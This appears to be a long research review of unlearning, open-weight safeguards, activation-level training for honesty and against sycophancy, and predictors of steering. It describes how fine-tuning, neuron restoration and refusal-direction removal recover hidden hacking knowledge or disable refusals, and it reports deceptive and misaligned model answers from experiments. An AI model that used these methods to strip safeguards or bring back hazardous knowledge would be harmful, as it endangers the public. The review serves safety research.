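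Fine-tuning is a stronger test. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), an earlier benchmark of password-locked and circuit-broken models, found that fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities but adding steering vectors did not. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods, which train a model to forget something, fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. It includes Zou and colleagues' 2024 work among these methods.

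Recovery after fine-tuning would prove little if the fine-tuning had taught the model the missing facts again. Deeb and Roger ruled this out in 2024 by fine-tuning models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to the abstract on the MATS website, so most of the facts left out of the fine-tuning must still have been in the weights. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives a plausible reason, which is that most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so a little fine-tuning is enough to reconnect questions to mechanisms that are still there.

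Prompts alone can sometimes recover information that a model was supposed to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of models that could pass standard tests of forgetting. The researchers recovered the information by changing the questions and prompting strategically. This worked in as many as 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

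### What single neurons reveal

These experiments recover the knowledge but don't explain how training hid it. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked for the mechanism in public models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), concludes that most of the training methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that altering a few dozen of 460,000 neurons brought the hacking knowledge back.

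In the usual test, the model picks the letter of an answer to each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the 23 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before.

Examining individual neurons helped researchers see why. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the model's feedforward networks. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so researchers can see what it contributes as well as which texts activate it. In several models, restoring a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed correct answers the top choice again. Such a small change could hardly have supplied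 the facts if training had erased them.

凤凰网 describes two ways in which training hid the models' knowledge. In models trained with four of the methods, including NPO and TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the model suppresses it just before the output. These methods increased the activity of a group of neurons that respond to all text by a factor of 3 to 50, and by up to hundreds in TAR. In other models, cybersecurity text scrambles the computation, much like a backdoor trigger. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test produced this second kind of model.

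Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, hid knowledge largely by shifting the activations for cybersecurity questions in a single direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Circuit breakers also disrupt the model's computation on a certain kind of text, so they may hide knowledge in a similar way, but the failure of fixed edits in Le and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would be harder to undo.

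A neuron's fixed vector can also serve as a steering vector, without contrast pairs or training. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Removing one fact cleanly may be difficult because the same neuron can contribute to unrelated facts. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove the fact about the tool could damage the fact about the Gospel's author.

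### Protections for open-weight models

If the knowledge is still there, someone who downloads a model may only need to switch off its refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested this on two protections against harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general abilities. Neither method pushes harmful activations away as circuit breakers do. Only TAR's loss has a term for activations, and that term only keeps activations on benign text from changing.

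The table gives the percentage of requests in the BeaverTails benchmark that got a harmful answer before and after the attackers removed refusal directions from the weights.

| Llama model | Ordinary | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15 → 68 | 5 → 38 | 4 → 16 |
| 3B | 16 → 59 | 3 → 41 | 6 → 22 |
| 8B | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |

The attackers had many tries at each request (96 for the 8B models), and a single success counted. With one edit chosen beforehand on other prompts, they got harmful answers to 58% of requests from the 8B SEAM model but only 6% from the TAR model, barely more than without an attack. TAR did worse on another benchmark, AdvBench, where the full attack succeeded on more than 60% of requests. Forcing the first words of the answer was a much weaker attack on the 8B models. It succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests with SEAM and 9% with TAR.

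Kuo and colleagues think the protections fail because they are designed to stop attackers from teaching the model something harmful, when the model already learned a good deal of harmful material in its original training. They also note earlier findings that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure can defeat such protections. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), found more generally that a defence built for one stage of a model's life rarely works against attacks from another stage. To address the problem, Kuo and colleagues included the removal of refusal directions in the safety training, which lowered the success of their attacks by 10–20%.

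### The case for raising the cost

A protection that a determined attacker can undo may still be worth having. Most people who want a harmful answer will not edit weights or optimise embeddings, and users of a hosted model can't, because the company keeps the weights. For hosted models, it matters more that circuit breakers and similar defences stopped nearly all of the transferred attacks. TAR's results also support this view, since its 26% is far from zero but much lower than the 85% for the ordinary 8B model under the same attack.

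Training can also slow the recovery of a removed capability. A summary of work on *selective gradient masking* from Anthropic's Fellows programme reports that restoring the capability took seven times as much retraining as with traditional unlearning. That is still a modest obstacle if a few steps of fine-tuning can undo the older methods.

The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because one skilled person can carry out the attack and then share the altered model with everyone else. It also depends on the difficulty of the easiest attack, which may not be the one the defense was designed to stop. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning difficult, but an attacker can remove a refusal direction instead.

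## Training experiments: activation objectives for honesty, sycophancy and character

Flattery, dishonesty and making things up can appear in the answer to almost any question, so training against them has to change the model more broadly than losses aimed at harmful requests, which affect how it handles one kind of text. Intervening on activations during training can do this, and in some experiments it almost eliminated a trait that the model would otherwise have learned from the training data. The side effects on refusal and on learning are harder to predict. Only a few studies also trained the same model with an ordinary loss on its outputs, and in those the output loss usually worked at least as well. The main exception was sycophancy.

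### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are differences in means for character traits such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination. The method needs only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For evil, the model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and the other telling it to be helpful. A second model discards answers that don't show the intended behaviour. The vector, e, is the mean activation of the evil answers minus that of the helpful ones, with activations averaged over all the tokens of each answer.

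Subtracting e from a finished model's activations is ordinary steering. Preventative steering instead *adds* e during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. A small example shows how this can keep the model from acquiring the trait. Suppose the new data fit best when activations reach 5 on the trait's axis, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 5. If steering already supplies the 5, training doesn't push the weights along this axis, and the model is back at 0 when the steering stops. If steering supplies 8, training changes the weights to contribute −3, and the finished model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

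Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared preventative steering with steering a finished model. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which had the side effect of making it hallucinate more. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering the finished model until it hallucinated no more than before fine-tuning reduced that accuracy to 37%, while preventative steering kept hallucination equally low with an accuracy of 79%. Preventative steering also left general knowledge intact. On harmless medical data, it lowered sycophancy and hallucination from modest starting levels to about zero, as expected from the −3 in the example.

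*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) is an independent test of the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four such datasets. Without a defence, 4% to 26% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding an evil vector during training reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.8%, an average cut of 96.6%. A training-time system prompt telling the model to be evil, which applies the same idea in words, removed only a third to a half of the misalignment.

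Preventative steering often also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. After training on bad legal advice, the model gave bad answers to 22.7% of legal questions without steering and 3.9% with it. That may be welcome when the task is harmful, but it shows that the vector blocks more than the spread to other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues reduced that spread by an average of 94.3% without intervening on the activations. They mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, chosen because misaligned models predict it badly, and this hardly affected what the model learned about the narrow task.

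The method failed in reinforcement learning. Without steering, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics, but it stayed at 66% with a weak evil vector and fell to 38% with a strong one. Ordinary fine-tuning uses fixed training answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the steered model writes its own, so a vector that makes those answers worse probably leaves it with little to learn from.

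### Side effects on refusal

Chen and Arditi checked general knowledge but not safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, and also measured refusal. The trait was much harder to suppress than in the earlier tests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 89% to 100%, and the strongest steering still left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain much of the difference.

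The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than hallucination. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5 14B. Most of the drop came at low strengths, while the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. The hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal, because the same models gave far fewer harmful answers after training on the sycophancy data (8% in Llama). The vector may therefore have prevented that damage rather than made the models safer than they were originally.

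Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In Qwen2.5 14B, one benchmark showed no change, another improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be noise. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of the experiments, so they did not reveal the changes in refusal.

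### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions from a model's activations during training rather than adding them. Researchers inspect the activations to choose unwanted directions, then project them out at every training step. A weight change that only moved activations along a removed direction would not affect the loss, so training does not encourage it. After training, the model runs without the ablation. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

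Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found persona directions in Qwen2.5 14B by having the model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Projecting out these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. As a control, Nadaf projected out the same number of random directions, which left the rate at 27.5%.

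The timing of the removal made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. So the model seems to need these directions to acquire the disposition, but can express much of it without them. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the trained weights failed.

The narrow behaviour also disappeared, its score falling from 0.90 to zero, although Nadaf had required in advance that it stay within 5 points. The score comes from the same judge's rating of alignment, so it would fall whenever the answers became better aligned, and it can't show whether the model lost anything else. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same projection. Giving reckless advice in one field may be part of the same disposition, in which case no intervention could keep one and remove the other.

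Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5 away from a misaligned-persona direction while fine-tuning all its weights on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50% in each of three runs, while random vectors left it at or below its starting level. They conclude that removing the direction reduces misalignment with some datasets but increases it with others, such as openly harmful advice.

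A simpler explanation is that steering away is the opposite of preventative steering. In the earlier example, fitting the data requires 5 on the trait's axis. If steering supplies −3, the weights have to learn 8, and that 8 remains when the steering stops. A sign error in preventative steering could therefore double the problem it was supposed to prevent. Projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights do, so the weights have nothing to compensate for. Nadaf's success with openly harmful advice is consistent with this explanation, although the two experiments also differed in model size and in how much of the network they trained.

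### Predicting what training data will do

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used persona vectors to screen data before training. They projected onto the vector the activations for the training answers and for the model's own answers to the same questions. If the training answers have much higher projections, training on them should push the model towards the trait.

Predictions of this kind can look more accurate than they are. Nadaf forecast the effect of training from how much the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Across 75 groups of test prompts, the forecast had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training later produced, mostly because some prompts were easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The forecast also predicted more misalignment from training on insecure code than from training on the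 same code presented as teaching material. But when the models wrote free answers, those trained on the insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching material 4.5% to 8.0%.

Drake and Eberstadt scored four harmful datasets based on how much the persona direction helps the model fit them, and the scores correctly ranked the datasets by the misalignment they cause. A random ranking of four items would be correct one time in 24. In their other results, misalignment also varied with the training method, which a score computed from the data alone would miss. When they trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code using small add-on matrices, its activations moved slightly towards the persona direction and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same code instead, the activations moved slightly away from that direction and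 0.3% of the answers were misaligned.

### Making "self" and "other" look alike

Persona vectors need a system prompt that brings out the bad trait. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, start from an idea about empathy, that people whose brains represent themselves and others similarly are less inclined to deceive. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they refer to the model or to someone called Bob, and train the model to reduce

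loss = | A_self − A_other |²

where each A is the output of the attention component at one layer.

In the test, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object. Bob, a burglar, wants to steal it too and asks which room the object is in. Carauleanu and colleagues count an answer as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap object. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

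| Model | Original | Told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

Conversation scores fell by about 0.4 points out of ten in the two larger models and didn't fall in Mistral. The models still identified where Bob believed an object was when his view differed from theirs (95% accuracy in the largest model, 100% in the others), so training hadn't erased the distinction between self and other.

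It is less clear that the models became more honest. Like the test scenario, the training prompts are about stealing an object and recommending a room, either to "yourself" or to Bob. A thief advising himself would name the room with the valuable object, so a model that treats the two prompts alike will give Bob the same answer. Training on the sentence "the expensive object is in the kitchen" might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test this. It compares the training only with the honesty prompt, which conflicts with the scenario's instruction to stop others from stealing the object.

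The training's effect partly transferred to other stories, which is some evidence of a broader change. In a treasure hunt and an escape room, deception fell from about 100% to under 7% in both larger models. In Mistral, it stayed at 99.7% in the treasure hunt and fell only to 59.2% in the escape room. Deception was also only loosely related to the distance between self and other activations. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 percentage points, although this distance didn't change at all in the feedforward layers. The distance shrank as expected only in the attention layers, where the researchers had applied the loss.

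### An honesty adapter without labelled answers

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trains a reversible adapter that changes some of the model's weight matrices by an amount that depends on a setting α. At +1 the adapter should make the model more honest, at −1 less honest, and at 0 it does nothing. Training uses 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and no labeled answers.

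Write d for the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, and δ₊ and δ₋ for the changes in that difference when α is +1 and −1. The central quantity is

a = cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d) · s

where s, between 0 and 1, is larger when the changes stay within a chosen subspace. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.8 and s is 1, a is −0.64. Training pushes a down, so the two settings come to move activations in opposite ways along d. Two further terms act on the outputs. One limits how far the next-token probabilities can shift, and the other requires the two settings to change the model's preferences in opposite directions.

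Clark tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas quite unlike the training prompts. In Gemma 3 1B, it scored 31.2 on a measure that rewards intended changes of answer and penalises unintended ones. A prompt written by another language model scored 13.0, a simple honesty prompt 4.5 and an averaged steering vector zero.

The raw counts are less flattering. The adapter changed 29.9% of the honesty answers in the intended direction or the reverse, with only 1.9% going the wrong way, but it also changed 47.0% of the answers to control questions about things like arithmetic and favourite colours. The simple prompt changed 10.0% and 13.4%. For each useful change, then, the adapter caused about as many irrelevant ones as the prompt did, and it may have been stronger rather than more precise. (There were only 40 control questions.)

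Results also varied between training runs and models. After further searching over settings, the method reached 43.9 in Gemma 3 12B, but never more than 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Clark also removed or replaced most parts of the method, one at a time. Restricting the activation loss to a random subspace reduced the score from 21.4 to 8.3, and dropping the limit on output probabilities reduced it to 5.2. The activation and output terms both seem to matter, though Clark did not train the adapter with the output terms alone.

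### Activation losses against output losses

Kaczér and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested two losses meant to keep the model close to the original during fine-tuning on the four harmful datasets. LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at every fifth layer, while a KL penalty limits changes in the output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

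| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Activation penalty | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Output penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The activation penalty did almost nothing, but it also didn't make it harder for the model to learn anything else, including the narrow harmful tasks and an artificial algebra in which the usual symbols swap meanings. The output penalty stopped the model from learning that algebra at all. The activation penalty may have been set too low to constrain the model, so the result is poor evidence against activation losses in general.

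A better test comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak. In activation consistency training (ACT), the model has to process the wrapped prompt as it originally processed the clean one:

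loss = average of | h(wrapped) − h₀(clean) |²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training, and the average covers all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share. The output version, BCT, trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer it originally gave to the clean one.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with ACT raised this only to 64%, less than half the gain from matching the clean activations exactly. The table covers five models, and each cell gives the percentage with no training, with ACT and with BCT.

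| Model | Resisted wrong suggestions | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 / 64 / 62 | 54 / 17 / 2 | 95 / 93 / 92 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 / 82 / 80 | 71 / 14 / 4 | 93 / 95 / 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 73 / 74 | 89 / 72 / 34 | 98 / 100 / 92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 / 80 / 80 | 76 / 56 / 11 | 97 / 100 / 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 87 / 89 | 68 / 52 / 3 | 98 / 95 / 73 |

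ACT and BCT were about equally effective against sycophancy, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks. BCT also made the models refuse more harmless requests, especially Gemini. ACT may have had milder side effects only because it was a weaker intervention, since some BCT runs with other settings also showed smaller losses in helpfulness, along with smaller safety gains. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that they were wrong to expect ACT to be much better if it worked at all.

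Activation losses did better against sycophancy in a follow-up, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The paper added two variants, one that matches attention patterns and one that matches activity inside the feedforward networks. Both beat BCT on new sycophancy questions, averaged over five models. The attention variant reduced the measured bias to about 2% of its original level.

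BCT clearly outperformed the activation losses where the problem develops in the answer rather than the prompt. It completely stopped attacks that write the first words of the model's answer. The activation losses had almost nothing to train on in this case, because the prompt is the same with and without the forced opening and the model processes text from left to right, so the activations on the prompt presumably match already. Gemma 3 27B also began to write as if distressed when users repeatedly rejected its answers. BCT nearly eliminated this behavior, while all three activation losses made it worse.

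Training on outputs also has risks. The BCT model whose responses stayed calm under rejection also complied with more harmful requests, and its rate of successful jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment. Both versions use the model's own answers to clean prompts as their only standard of good behaviour.

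Combining ACT and BCT has shown no clear benefit, even though ACT acts on the prompt and BCT on the answer. When Irpan and colleagues used both at once on Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone, and the model answered about as many harmless requests. The activation loss had a very small weight, so BCT may have overwhelmed its effect. But Gautam and colleagues also tried alternating the methods and applying them one after the other, without success.

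The two methods also change the model differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with BCT, its answers to clean and wrapped prompts became more alike, but its activations on those prompts moved further apart.

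## Correlational studies: whether geometry predicts how well steering works

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, and developers would like to know which in advance. In multiple-choice tests, the geometry of the contrast data predicts this fairly well. Steering is stronger when the individual contrast pairs give similar directions, and when the two sides of the contrast lie far apart relative to their spread. The one study of written answers found no relationship, but it may not have measured geometry.

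### How much the effect of steering varies

Tan and colleagues tested averaged vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or opinion. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and scored the model's preference on each question as

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. If m is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and if m is 2, the first is about seven times as likely as the second. Tan and colleagues averaged m over the test questions at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the averages. They call the slope the steerability. If the average m is −1 at strength −1, 1 at strength 0 and 3 at strength 1, the steerability is 2.

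Steerability varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, nearly half the questions were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector made the model less likely to show the behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest linear account, in which adding a vector changes a later layer's reading by the same amount for every input.

The answer labels explain some of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data, so that "A" and "B" (or "Yes" and "No") stood for the behaviour equally often. The vectors still worked better when the behaviour had one label rather than the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. Suppose a vector raises the preference for the behaviour by 1 and also favours "A" over "B" by 2. Then m rises by 3 on questions where "A" shows the behaviour and falls by 1 where "B" does. The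 average effect is still +1, even though m falls on half the questions. In many datasets, though, most of the variation was unrelated to the labels.

Whether a behaviour is steerable seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, but their steerability scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The ordinary kind, Pearson's, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the rank kind, Spearman's, uses only their order.)

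Steerability also largely carried over to new prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and the rank correlation between steerability with and without these instructions was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred slightly better between prompts that made the unsteered model behave similarly. This is inconvenient because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

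### Agreement among the contrast pairs

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined activations to find out why steering is unreliable. They steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 on 36 datasets of the same kind, using 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 questions to test it. They measured directional agreement as the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences of the individual pairs.

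Agreement averaged 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets and 0.19 in the six least steerable. Across all 36 datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%.

Part of the first correlation is simple arithmetic. Differences that point in different ways partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. If all the differences have length L and the steering vector is s, then

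average cosine = |s| / L

An agreement of 0.48 therefore means that the steering vector is 48% as long as a typical difference, and an agreement of 0.19 means that it is 19% as long. This fits the measurements in Braun's thesis, where a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

Braun and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so the behaviours with high agreement also got a push about 2.5 times as large. The larger push can't explain all of the difference in steerability, because steering changed the average preference by 2.74 in the most steerable group and by only 0.29 in the least steerable, a factor of more than nine. A longer vector also shouldn't change which way a question moves, at least for small pushes. The correlation with anti-steerable questions is therefore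 better evidence that agreement matters.

The researchers also measured how well the two sides of the contrast separate along the steering direction. They projected every activation onto that direction and computed the discriminability index,

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

If the two means are 2 apart and each side has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. If the standard deviation is 2, the two sides overlap heavily and d′ is 1. Steering effects were larger and more reliable when d′ was higher. d′ also had a rank correlation of 0.71 with directional agreement, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

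Braun then asked whether other directions would separate the two sides better. In the least steerable datasets, the two sides overlapped along the steering direction, but a linear classifier found another direction that separated them completely. However, Braun fitted the classifier to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on those same activations. With more dimensions than data points, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sides perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only a test on new questions could show whether the model represents these behaviours clearly along a direction that averaging misses.

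### The signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai widened the search in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Of their 38 datasets, 26 were about personality and opinions, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio,

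SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the difference in means, and V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two sides, summed over all coordinates.

Suppose the positive activations are (5, 1) and (3, −1) and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The means are (4, 0) and (0, 0), so their difference μ is (4, 0) and |μ|² = 16. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each set, so the total variances V₊ and V₋ are both 2 and the SNR is 16/4 = 4. If the second coordinates were ±3 instead of ±1, the means would stay the same, but each total variance would rise to 10 and the SNR would fall to 16/20 = 0.8. In both cases d′ is 4, because it depends only on variation along the steering direction, whereas the SNR depends on variation in every direction. Multiplying all the activations by 10 would leave both measures unchanged, although the distance between the means would grow from 4 to 40.

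Across all the models and datasets, the SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76, accounting for about 58% of the variation. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82, so Braun and colleagues' finding holds well beyond Llama 2. More elaborate descriptions of the geometry added little. For instance, an estimate of how many dimensions the differences occupy had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.39.

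Each data point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer, so the correlation could arise merely because some layers have both better separation and stronger steering, whatever the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this by removing the average differences between layers, and the correlation was still 0.74. It was also 0.74 when they instead removed the average differences between datasets, which tests whether steering a given behaviour works better at layers with a higher SNR. But the rank correlation was 0.56 in this second test, compared with 0.72 in the first. The SNR therefore seems a better guide to which behaviours will respond to steering than to which layer to use.

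### What the synthetic test adds

To find out why the SNR predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations by adding up known feature directions. One feature was stronger on the positive side on average, and the others were background. Since they knew the true direction, they could measure how closely μ pointed along it, and this closeness had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the SNR over 6,000 runs. The SNR had a much weaker correlation with the number of active background features (−0.33) and none with how much the features' directions overlapped. They infer that the SNR predicts steerability in real models because it tracks whether averaging has found the right direction.

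The 0.91 is less informative than it looks, because the way they built the data almost guarantees a high correlation. The background features have the same average strength on both sides, so only sampling noise can pull μ away from the true direction. With n examples on each side, the squared length of that noise is about (V₊ + V₋)/n. If SNR now stands for the ratio without sampling noise, this gives

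cosine with the true direction ≈ √( n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR) )

With 400 pairs, the simulation gives a cosine of about 0.89 at an SNR of 0.01 and about 0.53 at an SNR of 0.001. Recovery has to rise with the SNR in this simulation, but it may not in a language model.

The simulation also leaves out the most important problem for refusal, a second feature that differs between the two sides. In the earlier chemistry example, the topic feature changed the difference in means from (1, 0) to (1, 4), which turns the vector away from refusal. The change also raises |μ|² from 1 to 17, so the SNR rises unless the variance grows by at least the same factor. A vector can therefore have a high SNR, meaning that more data would hardly change it, and still be the wrong one. This risk is smaller for multiple-choice pairs that differ only in the answer than for harmful and harmless prompts from different sources.

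### A null result on written answers

Bas and Novak found that separation did not predict success across the 50 behaviours they also used to compare steering with prompting (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756). Fifty behaviours are enough to make this null result meaningful. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a correlation close to the 0.76 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found.

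Bas and Novak describe their predictor in two different ways, so it is unclear what they correlated. They first call it the mean difference in activations between positive and negative examples. When they list the statistics, they call it the difference in trait expression, which would be a measure of how much more strongly the positive examples display the trait according to the judge, not a measure of geometry.

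The published slope and correlation suggest that the predictor was a trait score rather than a distance between activations. Dividing a regression slope by the correlation gives the spread of the outcome relative to the spread of the predictor, which here is −0.055 / −0.045, or about 1.2. The predictor therefore varied almost as much between behaviours as the steered answers' trait scores, which run from 0 to 100. Such similar spreads would be natural if both variables were trait scores, but something of a coincidence if the predictor was a distance.

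If Bas and Novak did use activations, they used the distance between the means without dividing by the spread. Bhattarai and Alhanai used their 26 personality and opinion datasets to test how much this division matters. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary correlation with steerability, followed by the rank correlation.

| Model | Squared mean difference alone | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
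| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, the raw measure has an ordinary correlation of almost exactly zero, but its rank correlation of 0.49 shows that the raw distance still carries some information. Bhattarai and Alhanai also pooled all the layers. Activations usually get longer in later layers, which can produce large raw distances where steering works poorly. Bas and Novak didn't have this problem because they worked only at layer 15.

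Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't rescale their vectors either, so a longer μ should give both a steeper slope and a higher SNR. If length alone explained why SNR predicts steerability, the squared mean difference would predict it at least as well as the full ratio. In the table, it does so only for Qwen 3 4B.

Another weakness of raw distance is that sampling noise lengthens a vector. Bas and Novak saw the distance shrink as they added contrast examples, while steering improved. Using a single layer, however, probably doesn't explain the null result. Braun and colleagues also used one layer, and after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for layers, the SNR still correlated with steerability at 0.64 in Llama 3.1 8B.

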